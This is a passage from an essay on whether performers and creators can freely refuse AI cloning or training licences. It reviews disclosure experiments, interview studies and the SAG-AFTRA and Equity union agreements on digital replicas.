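Mandatory terms can block deals that both sides want. A newcomer with no live bookings might let an agency clone her voice for almost nothing, to get her name known. If the law guarantees her half of the revenue, the agency may decide that an unknown voice isn't worth cloning. She might reasonably object to a legislature overruling her judgment about her own career.

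Peppet calls don't-use rules "inherently paternalistic", but he explains them as forbidding a deal because its harm to society outweighs its benefits, for example when insurers discriminate against people with genetic disorders. Paternalism usually means restricting someone for her own good. A rule that stops the newcomer from underselling Ruth restricts the newcomer for Ruth's good, so the newcomer's complaint is that the law sacrifices her interests to an established rival's.

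Sometimes a rule helps everyone it restricts. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) described ice hockey players who went without helmets because their opponents did. One player admitted that going without was foolish and said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. The ten creators who each fall from 10 to 6 are in a similar position. All of them could vote for a rule against sharing without thinking that the others need protecting from themselves.

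Performers are less alike than those ten creators. A helmet rule burdens each player about equally, whereas limits on cloning would most hurt actors who are ill, live far from a studio or have voices that copy unusually well. Supporters could respond by choosing milder terms. A law that ended every replica licence after two years would let the newcomer sign and ask for more once she was known, though an agency might pay her less for two years than for ten.

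### Who sets the price

A compulsory licence also needs an official price, and a badly set price can last for decades. Congress set the American rate for recording a song at two cents a copy in 1909 and did not raise it until 1978, after inflation had removed most of its value. India's committee proposes a share of revenue, which would at least grow with the industry.

Existing deals are a poor guide to the right share. If each signature lowers the next creator's price, a legal rate based on those deals would preserve the effects of competitive pressure. In the £20,000 example, a rate-setter who copied the market would choose £110,000 in total. A rate-setter who insisted on replacing the full £200,000 of live earnings would end the business, because the clones bring in only £150,000. Choosing a total between the two requires a judgment about how to divide the gains and losses, and both developers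 and owners would lobby over it.

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose that AI agents negotiate for creators and users under supervision, instead of having a single official price. If agents made millions of small deals cheap, the Indian committee's argument that individual licensing is unworkable would be much weaker. But cheap negotiation doesn't give creators more bargaining power. If their agents all agreed to hold out for more, that might be collusion, which Jurcys and Fenwick list among the failures supervisors would have to prevent.

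## Do people give in because others have? Experiments and interviews

Much of the argument so far assumes that Ruth would be less likely to sign if her colleagues had refused. Their eight signatures don't prove this, because all ten actors received the same offer in the same bad year, and each might have signed regardless of what the others did. Ruth might also follow her colleagues gladly, because their experience reassured her that the licence was safe. To show that competitive pressure is real, researchers need evidence that other people's agreement changes what reluctant people do, and that those people feel pushed.

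No published experiment seems to have tested this with real AI licences. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games about personal information, research on job applicants, a car insurer's records, and interviews with people whose work trains AI.

### Competing to be chosen

Ackfeld and Güth (2019) created a situation a little like Ruth's in *Personal Information Disclosure under Competition for Benefits*. At a laboratory in Cologne, 294 people answered twelve questions about themselves on a seven-point scale. The questions included whether lying is sometimes acceptable, whether they would take a well-paid job that hurt others, and whether winning mattered to them. Participants earned €3 for answering and did not yet know how the experimenters would use their answers.

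The experimenters then put them in groups of three. In each group, two candidates competed to decide how to divide €17 among all three players. Each candidate could show the third player any of the twelve answers, at 10 cents per answer.

The experiment varied how the winner was chosen and what candidates knew about their rival. In some groups, the third player chose between the candidates after seeing what they had revealed. In others, a computer chose at random, so revealing answers could not help anyone win. Some candidates also learned which questions their rival had revealed, though not the answers, and could then change their own choices. The others could change their choices too, but without this information.

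Competition alone doubled disclosure, from an average of 1.9 answers to 3.8. More than half of the candidates revealed nothing when the computer chose, compared with 13 per cent when the third player did. Learning about the rival made a difference only when the candidates were competing:

| Who chose the winner? | Did candidates see what their rival revealed? | People in these groups | Average changes per candidate |
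|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | No | 60 | 0.30 |
| Computer | Yes | 60 | 0.33 |
| Third player | No | 87 | 0.21 |
| Third player | Yes | 87 | 0.95 |

In the last row, 89 per cent of the changes were additional disclosures, and most changes copied the rival's choice.

Candidates who had revealed less than their rival made most of these changes, about 1.4 each. The experimenters asked everyone, "Did you feel compelled to reveal more information than you initially wanted to?" Candidates who learned they were behind in a competition scored 0.8 standard deviations above the average on this question, a large difference. Competition without the comparison did not clearly make candidates feel more compelled.

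This result fits the claim about peer pressure well, but it rests on few people. Judging by the reported percentages, only 27 candidates were behind in the groups with both competition and comparison. Of these, 44 per cent changed nothing, 30 per cent revealed more but stayed behind, and 22 per cent caught up or overtook their rival. The extra disclosure by candidates who were behind was statistically significant only by a weak standard, although the increase in their sense of pressure was significant by the usual one.

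The candidates might have revealed more simply because they had learned how much it took to win. Ackfeld and Güth doubt this, because candidates who were behind had, on average, already guessed that their rival would reveal more. But a candidate who had guessed how many answers their rival would reveal might still have learned which answers seemed worth revealing.

Giving in did not noticeably help the candidates who were behind. They lost 74 per cent of the time, about as often as similar candidates who never saw what their rival had done. The third players didn't benefit either. They tended to choose whoever revealed more, but in the competitive groups those candidates were no more generous with the money.

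Clients who prefer actors with clones could make the same mistake if they treat a clone as a sign of talent or reliability. But a client can also use a clone to make a recording, whereas the third player could use the answers only to judge the candidates.

### Unraveling with real people

*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) tested whether disclosure spreads from the best workers to the rest, as economic theory predicts. In one version, 72 people in Berlin played as workers in groups of six. Each worker had a different productivity and could pay 100 points to reveal it. A computer paid each worker who revealed their productivity that amount, and paid each of the others the average productivity of those who hadn't revealed theirs.

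Unraveling occurred often, but less often than the theory predicted. People usually stayed silent when that was better for them, but they often also stayed silent when they would have done better by disclosing. Less productive workers were especially likely to make this mistake.

Benndorf and colleagues think this could be because people reason only a few steps ahead. In the earlier example of five workers, worker 5 only needs to see that she is above average. Worker 2 has to realise that workers 3, 4 and 5 will all disclose and leave her in a group with worker 1.

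People also disclosed less when the researchers described the information as the worker's health than when they used neutral language. The researchers had invented the health conditions, so nobody revealed a real illness. If the word "health" alone makes people more reluctant, they may resist more when a company asks for their actual voice or face.

In *Voluntary Disclosure of Private Information and Unraveling in the Market for Lemons*, Benndorf (2018) replaced the computer with human employers. In Düsseldorf, 108 participants played 18 rounds, and two employers bid for each worker in each round. Disclosure cost either 100 points or 1 point. Benndorf also used three sets of productivities, which gave workers different reasons to disclose.

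| Cost of disclosing | Set of productivities | Predicted to disclose | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | A | 17% | 19% |
| 100 points | B | 83% | 44% |
| 100 points | C | 50% | 38% |
| 1 point | All three | 83% | 65% |

The largest gap was in set B at the higher cost, where theory predicted that five of the six workers would disclose but fewer than half did. Making disclosure almost free raised the overall rate from 34 to 65 per cent.

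The employers' behaviour helps explain the shortfall. Employers who hired a worker of known productivity kept about 13 per cent of it as profit, while they roughly broke even on silent workers. Workers therefore gained less by disclosing than the theory assumed, since it has employers bidding a worker's full value once they know it. An agency that keeps most of what a clone earns may likewise give actors less reason to sign.

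When disclosing cost 100 points, the most productive workers always disclosed to human employers, but did so 82 per cent of the time when a computer set the wages. Benndorf suggests that they may have disclosed less often in the computer version out of fairness, since disclosing lowered the other workers' pay. The first actors on a roster might hesitate for the same reason if they could see how signing would hurt Ruth. But the computer version also described productivity as health, which could explain the difference.

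With practice, workers' decisions came closer to the theory's predictions, and by the last round with human employers, 89 per cent matched. A new market for clones might therefore put little pressure on refusers at first and more later, once actors and clients had learned what to expect from each other.

These games show how money can make disclosure spread, but they provide little evidence about reluctance to disclose. The experimenters assigned each worker's productivity, so the workers had no personal secrets to protect.

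### The last silent applicants

Job applicants have personal reasons to keep quiet about their pay. Many American states and cities forbid employers to ask applicants about their past pay, but applicants may still volunteer it. For *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024), Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed about 1,000 American workers in 2019 and 2021 to find out whether they would.

About 28 per cent disclosed their salary without being asked, and another 47 per cent said they would if enough other applicants did. About a quarter would stay silent even then. Around 63 per cent would rather disclose an unflattering salary than be among the last 10 per cent who kept quiet. Men were more likely than women to volunteer their pay, especially if they thought others were doing so.

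These figures suggest that many people would give in at about the point Ruth has reached, where eight of ten colleagues have signed. But the questions about other applicants were hypothetical, and people often misjudge what they would do. Volunteering did increase by six to eight percentage points between the two surveys, but Agan and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused this, and the pandemic had changed the job market in the meantime.

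The applicants had some reason to worry that staying silent would hurt them. In a field experiment with hundreds of recruiters and more than 2,000 job applications, Agan, Cowgill and Gee, in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, randomly varied whether applicants disclosed their salaries. Recruiters thought worse of those who did not. Agan and colleagues report that recruiters penalised women less than men for silence because they correctly expected women to disclose less often. This supports the earlier suggestion that clients would read less into an actor's refusal to be cloned if they knew that many actors objected to cloning.

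Highly paid applicants who disclosed their salaries received higher offers but fewer callbacks, partly because recruiters assumed they had other options. An actor with a clone could face a similarly mixed reaction if some clients took the clone to mean she no longer wanted live work.

### Drivers who refused a tracker

Peppet predicted that discounts for drivers who accepted monitoring would turn into penalties for those who refused. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied one such discount programme, using records of more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a monitoring device into their car for up to six months. Those who agreed got an average of 4.6 per cent off their first premium and, if they completed the programme, an average of about 7 per cent off later premiums.

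Only 10 to 20 per cent of drivers completed the monitoring. They were safer than the rest, with 22 per cent fewer claims in the period after monitoring ended. An insurer therefore had good reason to think worse of drivers who refused, yet that did not push most of them into accepting monitoring.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored about as much as losing $93. This figure, which comes from a model of drivers' choices, includes the effort of driving carefully and the inconvenience of joining as well as the loss of privacy. The average six-month premium was $632, so a 7 per cent discount would save about $44 on each premium. Many drivers could sensibly decide that this saving was not worth being monitored for.

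Competition between insurers also protected drivers who refused monitoring, because they could have gone to a rival if the company had charged them more. In the three states that the researchers used to model drivers' choices, no rival had a monitoring programme until the second half of 2016. The company also charged everyone the same basic price, whether or not they agreed to monitoring, so those who refused lost a discount but could still buy insurance on the usual terms.

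Ruth doesn't have this protection, because her live bookings fall as clients switch to clones. Most of her colleagues have also signed, while most of the drivers refused. The insurer's records show that a voluntary programme can run for years without forcing everyone to join, but they don't show what would have happened if 80 per cent had joined. Jin and Vasserman avoid applying their results to much higher participation.

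Nine of the ten largest American insurers now offer monitoring, and a few smaller ones require it of every customer, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. Drivers who object can still avoid those few, but they would have much less choice if the large insurers also required it.

### What people say about refusing

Interviews can show how people experience a request for their work or data. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. The researchers found them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers.

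Almost all of them wanted companies to ask before training AI on their work, but some employees doubted they could say no. A Canadian software engineer at a large company said, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Others thought their employer didn't need to ask, because it had paid for the work and owned it. Several people were more protective of personal projects than of what they made at work.

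Kyi and colleagues conclude that when jobs are scarce and pay is falling, people may be free to refuse only in theory. This is plausible, but the engineer complained about who owned the code, and he would have had the same problem even if all his colleagues had objected.

Another programmer was fairly comfortable with AI training because the tools were still weak, but said he would be more reluctant if they began to threaten his job prospects. His early consent would therefore be weak evidence that he would agree later.

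For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. The paper describes a "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could. One example is Sabrina, a volunteer moderator whose online community supplies training data. As she saw it, she could either leave the community or accept that AI developers would use her work.

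Sabrina's case involves her peers more than the engineer's does, because she would lose less by leaving if the other members left too. Even so, the platform creates the problem by requiring her to accept AI training to take part. If it let members opt out of training, she could refuse and stay with the other members.

Falen, who labels data for a mental-health company, was in a much better position to refuse work. If a therapy session was too distressing to work on, she could decline it and the company would give her another. She lost little by refusing, so her agreement to label the other sessions is better evidence that she was willing.

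Voice actors' ability to refuse depended partly on having help. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* reports interviews with 20 professionals who had four to 20 years of experience. One said that actors glance at a contract knowing they have to sign it. But when a television client would not promise to keep that actor's recordings away from AI, the actor and an agent turned the job down together. Very few interviewees had an agent or close contacts with clients, and the less experienced actors without such help tended to accept unclear terms.

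These three studies are too small to show how common such experiences are. Activists and people worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part, particularly in the study by Ajmani and colleagues, who recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists. The interviews are good evidence that some people feel unable to refuse, but in the cases described here the pressure came mainly from an employer, a client or a platform, and nobody said they had agreed because colleagues had.

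### An experiment with real licences

A better test would offer working voice actors a real cloning licence and vary how many of their peers had already signed. For example, an agency could set up several catalogues with room for ten voices each, some starting with two clones and others with eight. Researchers would assign each new actor to a catalogue at random, tell her truthfully how many places were taken, and offer every actor the same fee and one-year term. If actors signed more often when eight places were taken than when two were, the earlier signatures must have influenced them.

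That alone wouldn't prove that competition was the reason, since eight signatures might also persuade an actor that the licence was safe. The researchers could tell half of the actors about signatures for catalogues that serve their own clients, and the other half about signatures for catalogues in a language they don't work in. Signatures for the foreign-language catalogues could still reassure an actor, but she wouldn't lose bookings to the people who signed. If only the signatures of direct rivals had an effect, competition would be the most likely explanation.

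Suppose 40 per cent of actors would normally sign, and having eight direct rivals in the catalogue raised that to 55 per cent, while eight clones in another language made no difference. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 1,350 actors to detect this pattern, nearly as many as answered the National Association of Voice Actors' survey in 2026.

The researchers could also separate the ways rivals' signatures create pressure. If they kept refusals secret from clients, any remaining effect among direct rivals would more likely come from the clones replacing live work. Keeping the fee fixed would rule out a loss of bargaining power as a cause. To measure that loss, the researchers could run a second version in which the agency can change its offer.

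The researchers would identify reluctant actors by asking each one privately, before she heard what others had decided, for the lowest fee she would accept. Afterwards they would ask whether she had felt compelled and whether she would vote to ban the agency from selling clones of anyone. An actor who signs and then votes for the ban is in much the same position as the creators in the ten-creator example. If she votes against it, she probably wanted the deal. The researchers would also ask about her savings and other work to find out whether she had an acceptable alternative.

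Such an experiment could harm its participants by putting real pressure on their livelihoods. Short licences and a promise to delete every clone afterwards would limit the harm. The researchers could also compensate actors for any bookings they lost by refusing, but that would remove much of the pressure the experiment was meant to study.

An agency's own records might offer a safer test. If the agency had made its actors the same offer in alphabetical order, those late in the alphabet would have known of more signatures when they decided. But they would also have decided later, perhaps after live work had declined for other reasons. Researchers would therefore need several agencies that started at different times, so they could compare actors who decided in the same month but after different numbers of colleagues had signed.

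## Do union agreements protect a refusal? Actors in the United States and Britain

None of the ten actors on Ruth's roster can keep clones out of the catalogue by acting alone, but a union might be able to bargain for all of them. SAG-AFTRA went on strike for four months in 2023, partly over AI, and Equity, the British performers' union, threatened in December 2025 that its members would refuse body scans. Producers in both countries have since offered terms that require an actor's permission for each project that uses her replica. Those terms make it harder to copy an actor who refuses, but they do much less to help her keep the job.

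### What producers must tell an actor

SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains the film and television agreement that followed the 2023 strike. A producer who wants to scan an actor must tell her at least 48 hours ahead, or when hiring her if that is later. The producer must also give a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica, a phrase that California later put into AB 2602. The consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, and a paragraph in bold type is not enough, because the actor must sign or initial the consent separately.

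The actor's consent covers only the use that the studio described. The studio has to ask again before using the replica in another film or in a different way in the same film. A television studio can get permission for several episodes at once, but only if it names each episode and describes what the replica will do in it.

These rules addressed existing practices. Some producers had put consent to a "simulated likeness and voice" in the small print, or sent actors to be scanned mid-shoot without warning. The union considered the small-print clauses void, but no arbitrator had ruled on them.

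Because the studio owns the replica, the union compares the actor's veto to the rule on clips, which requires a studio to ask and pay an actor before reusing old footage of her. In both cases, the union has bargained for an exception to the studio's rights. An actor who works for a company outside the agreement doesn't get the exception unless she negotiates it herself or has it by law.

The 2023 agreement also exempted some uses from the veto. A producer did not need an actor's consent to have a replica speak her lines in another language, or to alter her performance as long as it stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" for the original work. Shaan Sharma, an actor on the union's negotiating committee, urged members to reject the deal and told NPR's del Barco (2023) that there were "so many loopholes, that it really isn't protection."

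### "The short answer is yes"

Members asked SAG-AFTRA whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who turned down a replica. "The short answer is yes," the union replied, and it repeated this in a bulletin the following March, *A.I. Consent* (2024). It explained that producers may reject anyone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and that some had made scans a condition of work before the agreement existed. It said actors would now at least know in advance and could decide whether they wanted the job.

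The background actor whose rent is due on Friday might be hired on Thursday evening for work on Friday morning, which would give her one night instead of 48 hours. She will know what the studio wants the replica for, and it can't put her in a second film without getting her consent again. But if she says no, the studio can call the next person on its list, and she still can't pay her rent. Her consent is better informed than it would have been before 2023, but no more voluntary by Olsaretti's standard.

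The limits on reuse may matter more to her colleagues than to her. Ruth's agency could sell its eight clones to any client for any script, which is why each signature hurt the actors who hadn't signed. A studio that needs new consent for every project can't build that kind of catalogue, and an actor who lets it use her replica in one crowd scene takes little work from anyone else. The agreement therefore reduces the competition that creates the pressure to sign, although it gives an actor under that pressure no right to the job.

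The agreement has no don't-use rule of the kind Peppet favours, so a producer may reject an actor for refusing a scan even if it could film the scene without one.

### Games, advertisements and the 2026 film agreement

SAG-AFTRA took the same approach in its 2025 commercials contracts. Advertisers must give 48 hours' notice before an actor works on the creation or use of a replica, with the same exception for late hiring, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). SAG-AFTRA reported that members approved the contracts by 96.9 per cent to 3.1.

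Video game performers got their agreement in 2025 after a strike that lasted nearly a year. It requires consent and disclosure for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Under the earlier film agreement, an actor who had agreed to a replica before a strike could not withdraw that consent once the strike began, so the studio could keep using the replica for whatever the actor had already approved.

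The union's 2026 film and television agreement, which runs until June 2030, went further in several places. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main changes.

| Issue | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a scan | Notice, description and consent | The producer also needs an "articulable business reason" |
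| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Dubbing into another language by replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica use during a strike | Allowed within earlier consent | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Replica that the actor supplies herself | Consent needed, price open to negotiation | At least a day performer's pay, plus any residuals |
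| Licensing performances to train outside AI systems | No rule | Notice to the union and a meeting if it asks |

A producer must now have a business reason for wanting to scan an actor, but doesn't have to volunteer that reason to the actor. The requirement should discourage producers from scanning everyone on set just in case, so fewer actors should have to refuse. It helps an actor less once she has been asked. If she lost a part because she refused a scan the producer had no business reason for, she might have grounds for a complaint, but she would first have to find out that there was no such reason. A producer that did have one can still give the part to someone else.

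Studios no longer need a scanner to make a replica of an actor, because they can build one from the footage they shot for the film. Before 2026, an actor who refused to be scanned could not be sure that she had prevented a copy. Under the rule on footage, the studio now needs her consent to use a replica, however it was made.

The minimum price for an actor's own replica could protect colleagues who refuse to have one. When the price was negotiable, an actor with a replica could undercut live performers by accepting very little. Now a replica costs at least as much as a day of live work, though it may still be cheaper if it replaces a week of live work.

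Under another change, producers may use audition recordings only for casting, which could help with the fake auditions that voice actors described in the *PRAC3* interviews. But the rule binds only studios that have signed the agreement, and they were probably not the ones posing as clients.

### Training without a veto

Many SAG-AFTRA members had wanted the union to stop studios from training AI on their performances. The union explained in 2023 that it could not get a ban in that round of negotiations, partly because the courts had not settled whether training required permission. The writers' and directors' unions had not won a ban either. Like the writers' union, SAG-AFTRA reserved the right to argue that existing agreements or laws already forbid such training.

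By 2026 the union had won the right to be told about some training deals. A studio must notify the union if it licenses performances for money to an unaffiliated company that uses them to train a commercial AI system for the public. If the union asks, the two sides then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The duty doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model on its films, and no performer can keep her work out of a deal by objecting.

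An actor can therefore refuse to let a studio build her replica, but the studio can still license hundreds of her scenes to an AI company. If the resulting model can generate convincing performers, it may compete with her anyway. The agreement gives her the most control over replicas of herself and almost none over the use of her work in bulk with other actors' work.

### Performers who are nobody's replica

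Even a unanimous refusal of replicas would put little pressure on studios if they could fill the roles with synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement required studios to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer, but didn't forbid the practice. Barnes reported that some members questioned the protections for this reason, and the union's critics expected background actors to lose the most work.

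Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the synthetic "actor" Tilly Norwood. A studio that cast a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund the amount a union member would have earned for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios found this unacceptable because they were not yet using synthetic performers and did not want to fix terms for a hypothetical practice.

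The studios agreed instead that they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film, a phrase nobody defined. A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain. If it breaks the rules, the union can take it to arbitration, and the damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned.

Suppose, for example, that a human actor would cost $1,500 and a synthetic performer $300. With a Tilly Tax of $1,500, the synthetic would cost $1,800, and the studio would save money by hiring the actor. Now suppose there is no tax, and the studio thinks it has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages could not exceed the actor's pay, the synthetic would cost at most $1,050 on average, which is still less than the actor. Damages would have to exceed $2,400 before hiring the actor became cheaper.

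The studio would also lose time. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, during which the studio may have to hold sound stages and a crew. He also thinks that uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule deters studios. It may deter a cautious studio planning one expensive film, but a studio that wins an early case will know roughly what counts as significant value and can plan around it.

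To justify a synthetic performer under this test, a studio must show that it adds significant value compared with a replica of a real performer, as well as with a live one. For a stunt that nobody could survive, for example, the union would ask why the studio can't use a member's replica. This protects members as a group, because a member has to consent to the replica and be paid for it. But it also steers the studio towards actors who are willing to be copied, so an actor who refuses loses the role to a colleague's replica instead of to a synthetic performer.

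The limits also don't protect an actor who might have played a part on screen if the part goes to a computer-generated character voiced by a live actor. They apply only to characters that give a clear impression of being human.

### A contract that 17.6 per cent voted for

Members approved the 2026 agreement in June with 91.42 per cent of the vote. The journalist Molly Se-kyung puts turnout at 19.25 per cent, which would mean that about 17.6 per cent of eligible members voted yes, about 1.7 per cent voted no, and 80.75 per cent did not vote.

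| Vote | Turnout | Yes, among those who voted | Yes, among all who could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA agreement, 2023 | Just over 38% | Almost 80% | About 30% |
| SAG-AFTRA agreement, 2026 | 19.25% | 91.42% | About 17.6% |
| Equity's non-binding ballot on scans, 2025 | 75.1% | 99.6% | About 75% |

Se-kyung considers the American result a clear mandate, while RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) questions how strong a mandate so low a turnout can give. Some members probably stayed away because they expected the deal to pass. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the talks had been free of drama and that few people expected members to reject the deal. Others may have had no stake in it. In 2023, all 145,000 union members could vote, although only about 60,000 worked under the film and television contract (Fortune, 2023).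 If the electorate was about the same size in 2026, roughly 25,500 people voted yes. Even if all of them were film and television actors, they would have been fewer than half of those the contract most affects.

Low turnout is a weak objection to this part of the agreement, because the members who voted approved minimum terms and did not consent to replicas on everyone's behalf. Each actor still has to sign her own consent before a studio can use her replica. A member who did not vote kept her right to refuse, and gained a right to notice and a description.

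Fewer than a fifth of SAG-AFTRA's members voted for the agreement, which is a stronger objection to what the union gave up than to what it gained. Members can't strike over AI until the agreement expires in 2030, as RedShark points out, and none of them can veto training. The studios proposed the fourth year because they wanted stability, and the union accepted only after they had made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). No member can exercise the right to refuse as a group alone, and the vote set that right aside for four years. The ban on using replicas during strikes will mostly become useful after the agreement expires.

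The union itself can consent to the use of a performer's likeness in one situation, when the performer is dead and the producer can't find their representative. SAG-AFTRA says it would first make sure the producer had tried every reasonable way to find the estate, and it plans to let members leave instructions. It presents this as an extra protection, because many American states do little to protect a likeness after death. That is a fair defence where nobody could otherwise refuse. But a performer who would have hated the idea and left no instructions still depends on the union to guess what they would have wanted.

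### The British ballot on refusing scans

Equity, the British actors' union, started with less protection than its American counterpart because its 2021 film and television agreement with Pact, the main association of British producers, had no terms on AI. After 18 months of talks, Equity asked its members whether they would use refusal to put pressure on producers.

Equity asked 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers who worked in film and television whether they were prepared to refuse on-set scans in order to win protections on AI. Of the 75.1 per cent who voted, 99.6 per cent said yes, according to C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote*. That is about 5,800 people, or three-quarters of those eligible to vote.

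The American union asked its whole membership, whereas Equity asked only people who work on these productions, so part of the difference in turnout is weak evidence about enthusiasm. The unions also asked members for different things. Members who say they are prepared to refuse give up nothing and are not bound to do so, much as with a conditional pledge that nobody enforces. A member might say yes to strengthen the union's bargaining position and still agree to be scanned when a director asked.

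Equity's ballot was only "indicative", so it gave no legal protection to an actor who refused a scan the next morning and was replaced by the producer. Equity would have had to hold a second, statutory ballot for industrial action to be legally protected, and it threatened to do so if Pact did not improve its offer.

In C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact*, Paul Fleming, the union's general secretary, described scans done without an agreement. He said actors arrived on set and were told, "Get in the booth, here's a rider you need to sign", with no chance to speak to an agent or the union. If his account is accurate, some of those signatures were doubtful regardless of competitive pressure, because the actors had no time to understand what they were signing.

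The producers described a much smaller problem. Pact told Screen Daily that most productions don't scan their cast, and that productions with many special effects had done so for years before generative AI. It said producers tell actors when and why they are scanning them, most commonly for editing, and follow the law on storing the data. It had already offered Equity terms on AI like those in other countries, and it objected that the union wanted protection against future uses that nobody could yet predict. Some producers also worried about extra paperwork and legal costs at a time when broadcasters were commissioning fewer programmes.

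Fleming said independent British producers were probably right that they didn't yet use much of this technology, but that American companies filming in Britain used the same agreements, and others would follow them. He feared that in three years Pact would describe scanning as a normal part of the job and ask why anyone had started to object. He was arguing for refusing early, before other people's acceptance made scanning a standard condition of work.

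### The ballot or the American deal

Pact sent Equity new wording on AI on 19 January 2026, the union's deadline. Fleming, who as a union leader has good reason to credit his members, said that the vote had "focused the minds of producers", according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). The dates give his claim some support. The American deal can't explain Pact's January offer, because SAG-AFTRA and the studios did not start negotiating until 9 February and reached their deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026).

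The ballot doesn't explain everything that Pact conceded, though, because the two sides were already making progress before it. Pact's Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, called the talks constructive, and The Canary reported significant progress on replicas and synthetic performers. The unresolved issue was training. Pact also said it had already offered protections in line with those abroad, which in 2025 would have included the 2023 American terms. Some form of consent for replicas was therefore probably available to British actors before anyone threatened to refuse a scan.

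After the American union secured its new deal, Equity treated it as a minimum. In a statement that The Canary (2026) published in June, Equity said its December ballot, which was aimed at Pact, had shown that members were determined to get "no less than this new standard". That month, Equity's members also approved an agreement with a separate group of Welsh producers, covering programmes for the broadcaster S4C. The agreement requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance.

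Equity and Pact announced their own deal in November. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that producers must get permission for each project, pay the performer when they use her replica, and limit access to people with a "legitimate business need". Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) adds that producers can no longer rely on "blanket consent", and that while a strike lasts they can't use a replica for anything that needs the actor's consent. The summary of the American agreement uses almost the same words for access and strikes.

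That resemblance suggests that much of the content came from the American deal, while the ballot helped to bring Pact back to negotiations. The large American studios had already accepted these terms at home, so they gave up little by accepting them in Britain too. A studio with an expensive effects film to shoot would also have preferred to agree rather than risk a cast that refused to be scanned.

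The outcome on training fits this explanation. Equity had sought informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI. In an appeal published by 4rfv, performers had called training a "red line" and said they would accept no deal without protection. EconoTimes reported that the November offer contained no explicit protection against it, but Equity recommended the offer anyway. If the threat of refusal had been strong enough to win whatever members cared about most, it should have won something on training. Instead, British actors got roughly what Americans had got, which also stopped short of a veto. Producers may have valued training rights more than scans, so a stronger threat might have moved them. Equity never held the statutory ballot that would have tested this.

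Fleming called the result "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer, which also raised minimum fees by 24 per cent for the biggest films and 9 per cent for television. A member who cared only about training had to weigh that omission against the pay rise and the rest of the package. Voting closed on 30 November 2026, and no result seems to have been reported by 5 December. If members accepted the offer, it will apply from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

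None of the reported British terms would stop a producer from choosing another actor if the first refuses a replica. The ballot gave actors some leverage while the union was negotiating, because thousands of people were threatening to refuse at once. After a settlement, each actor who gets a request must again decide alone.

### Stars, background actors and people outside the union

Stars need the union's terms least. SAG-AFTRA tells members they can negotiate extra protections, but a studio has a reason to grant them only if it wants that particular actor. If investors are funding a film because a star is in it, the studio can't simply replace her when she refuses. She might demand approval of every shot that uses her replica, or refuse to have one at all, and still get the part.

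A background actor can seldom demand more than the minimum, because the studio hired her partly for not being noticeable. The American agreement protects the total amount of work for background actors, but not the jobs of individuals who refuse scans. A producer can't use an actor's replica to avoid hiring her, so a producer that would have needed her for a week must employ her for the week. Nor can replicas count towards the number of background actors a production must employ on union terms. But if a scene needs 20 people and two of them refuse scans, the producer must still fill all 20 jobs and can give those two to somebody else.

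Actors with small speaking parts fall between stars and extras. They are easier to replace than a star, but a director who liked an audition may be willing to film the scene without a scan. Advance notice could help them more than it helps an extra hired the night before. Two days is long enough for an agent to ask whether the production needs a replica, and the new requirement of a business reason gives the agent a basis for the question.

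People outside the union benefit unevenly. In Britain, Fleming says members make up over three-quarters of the artists who work on the agreements, so up to a quarter are non-members, who had no vote in the December ballot. Non-members could also have weakened a refusal by members to be scanned, because a producer could have tried to fill a crowd scene with them, though it could hardly have replaced a lead actor halfway through a film. One reason SAG-AFTRA gave for not seeking to ban AI altogether was that it has no control over companies it doesn't bargain with. Stricter terms might push some work towards those companies.

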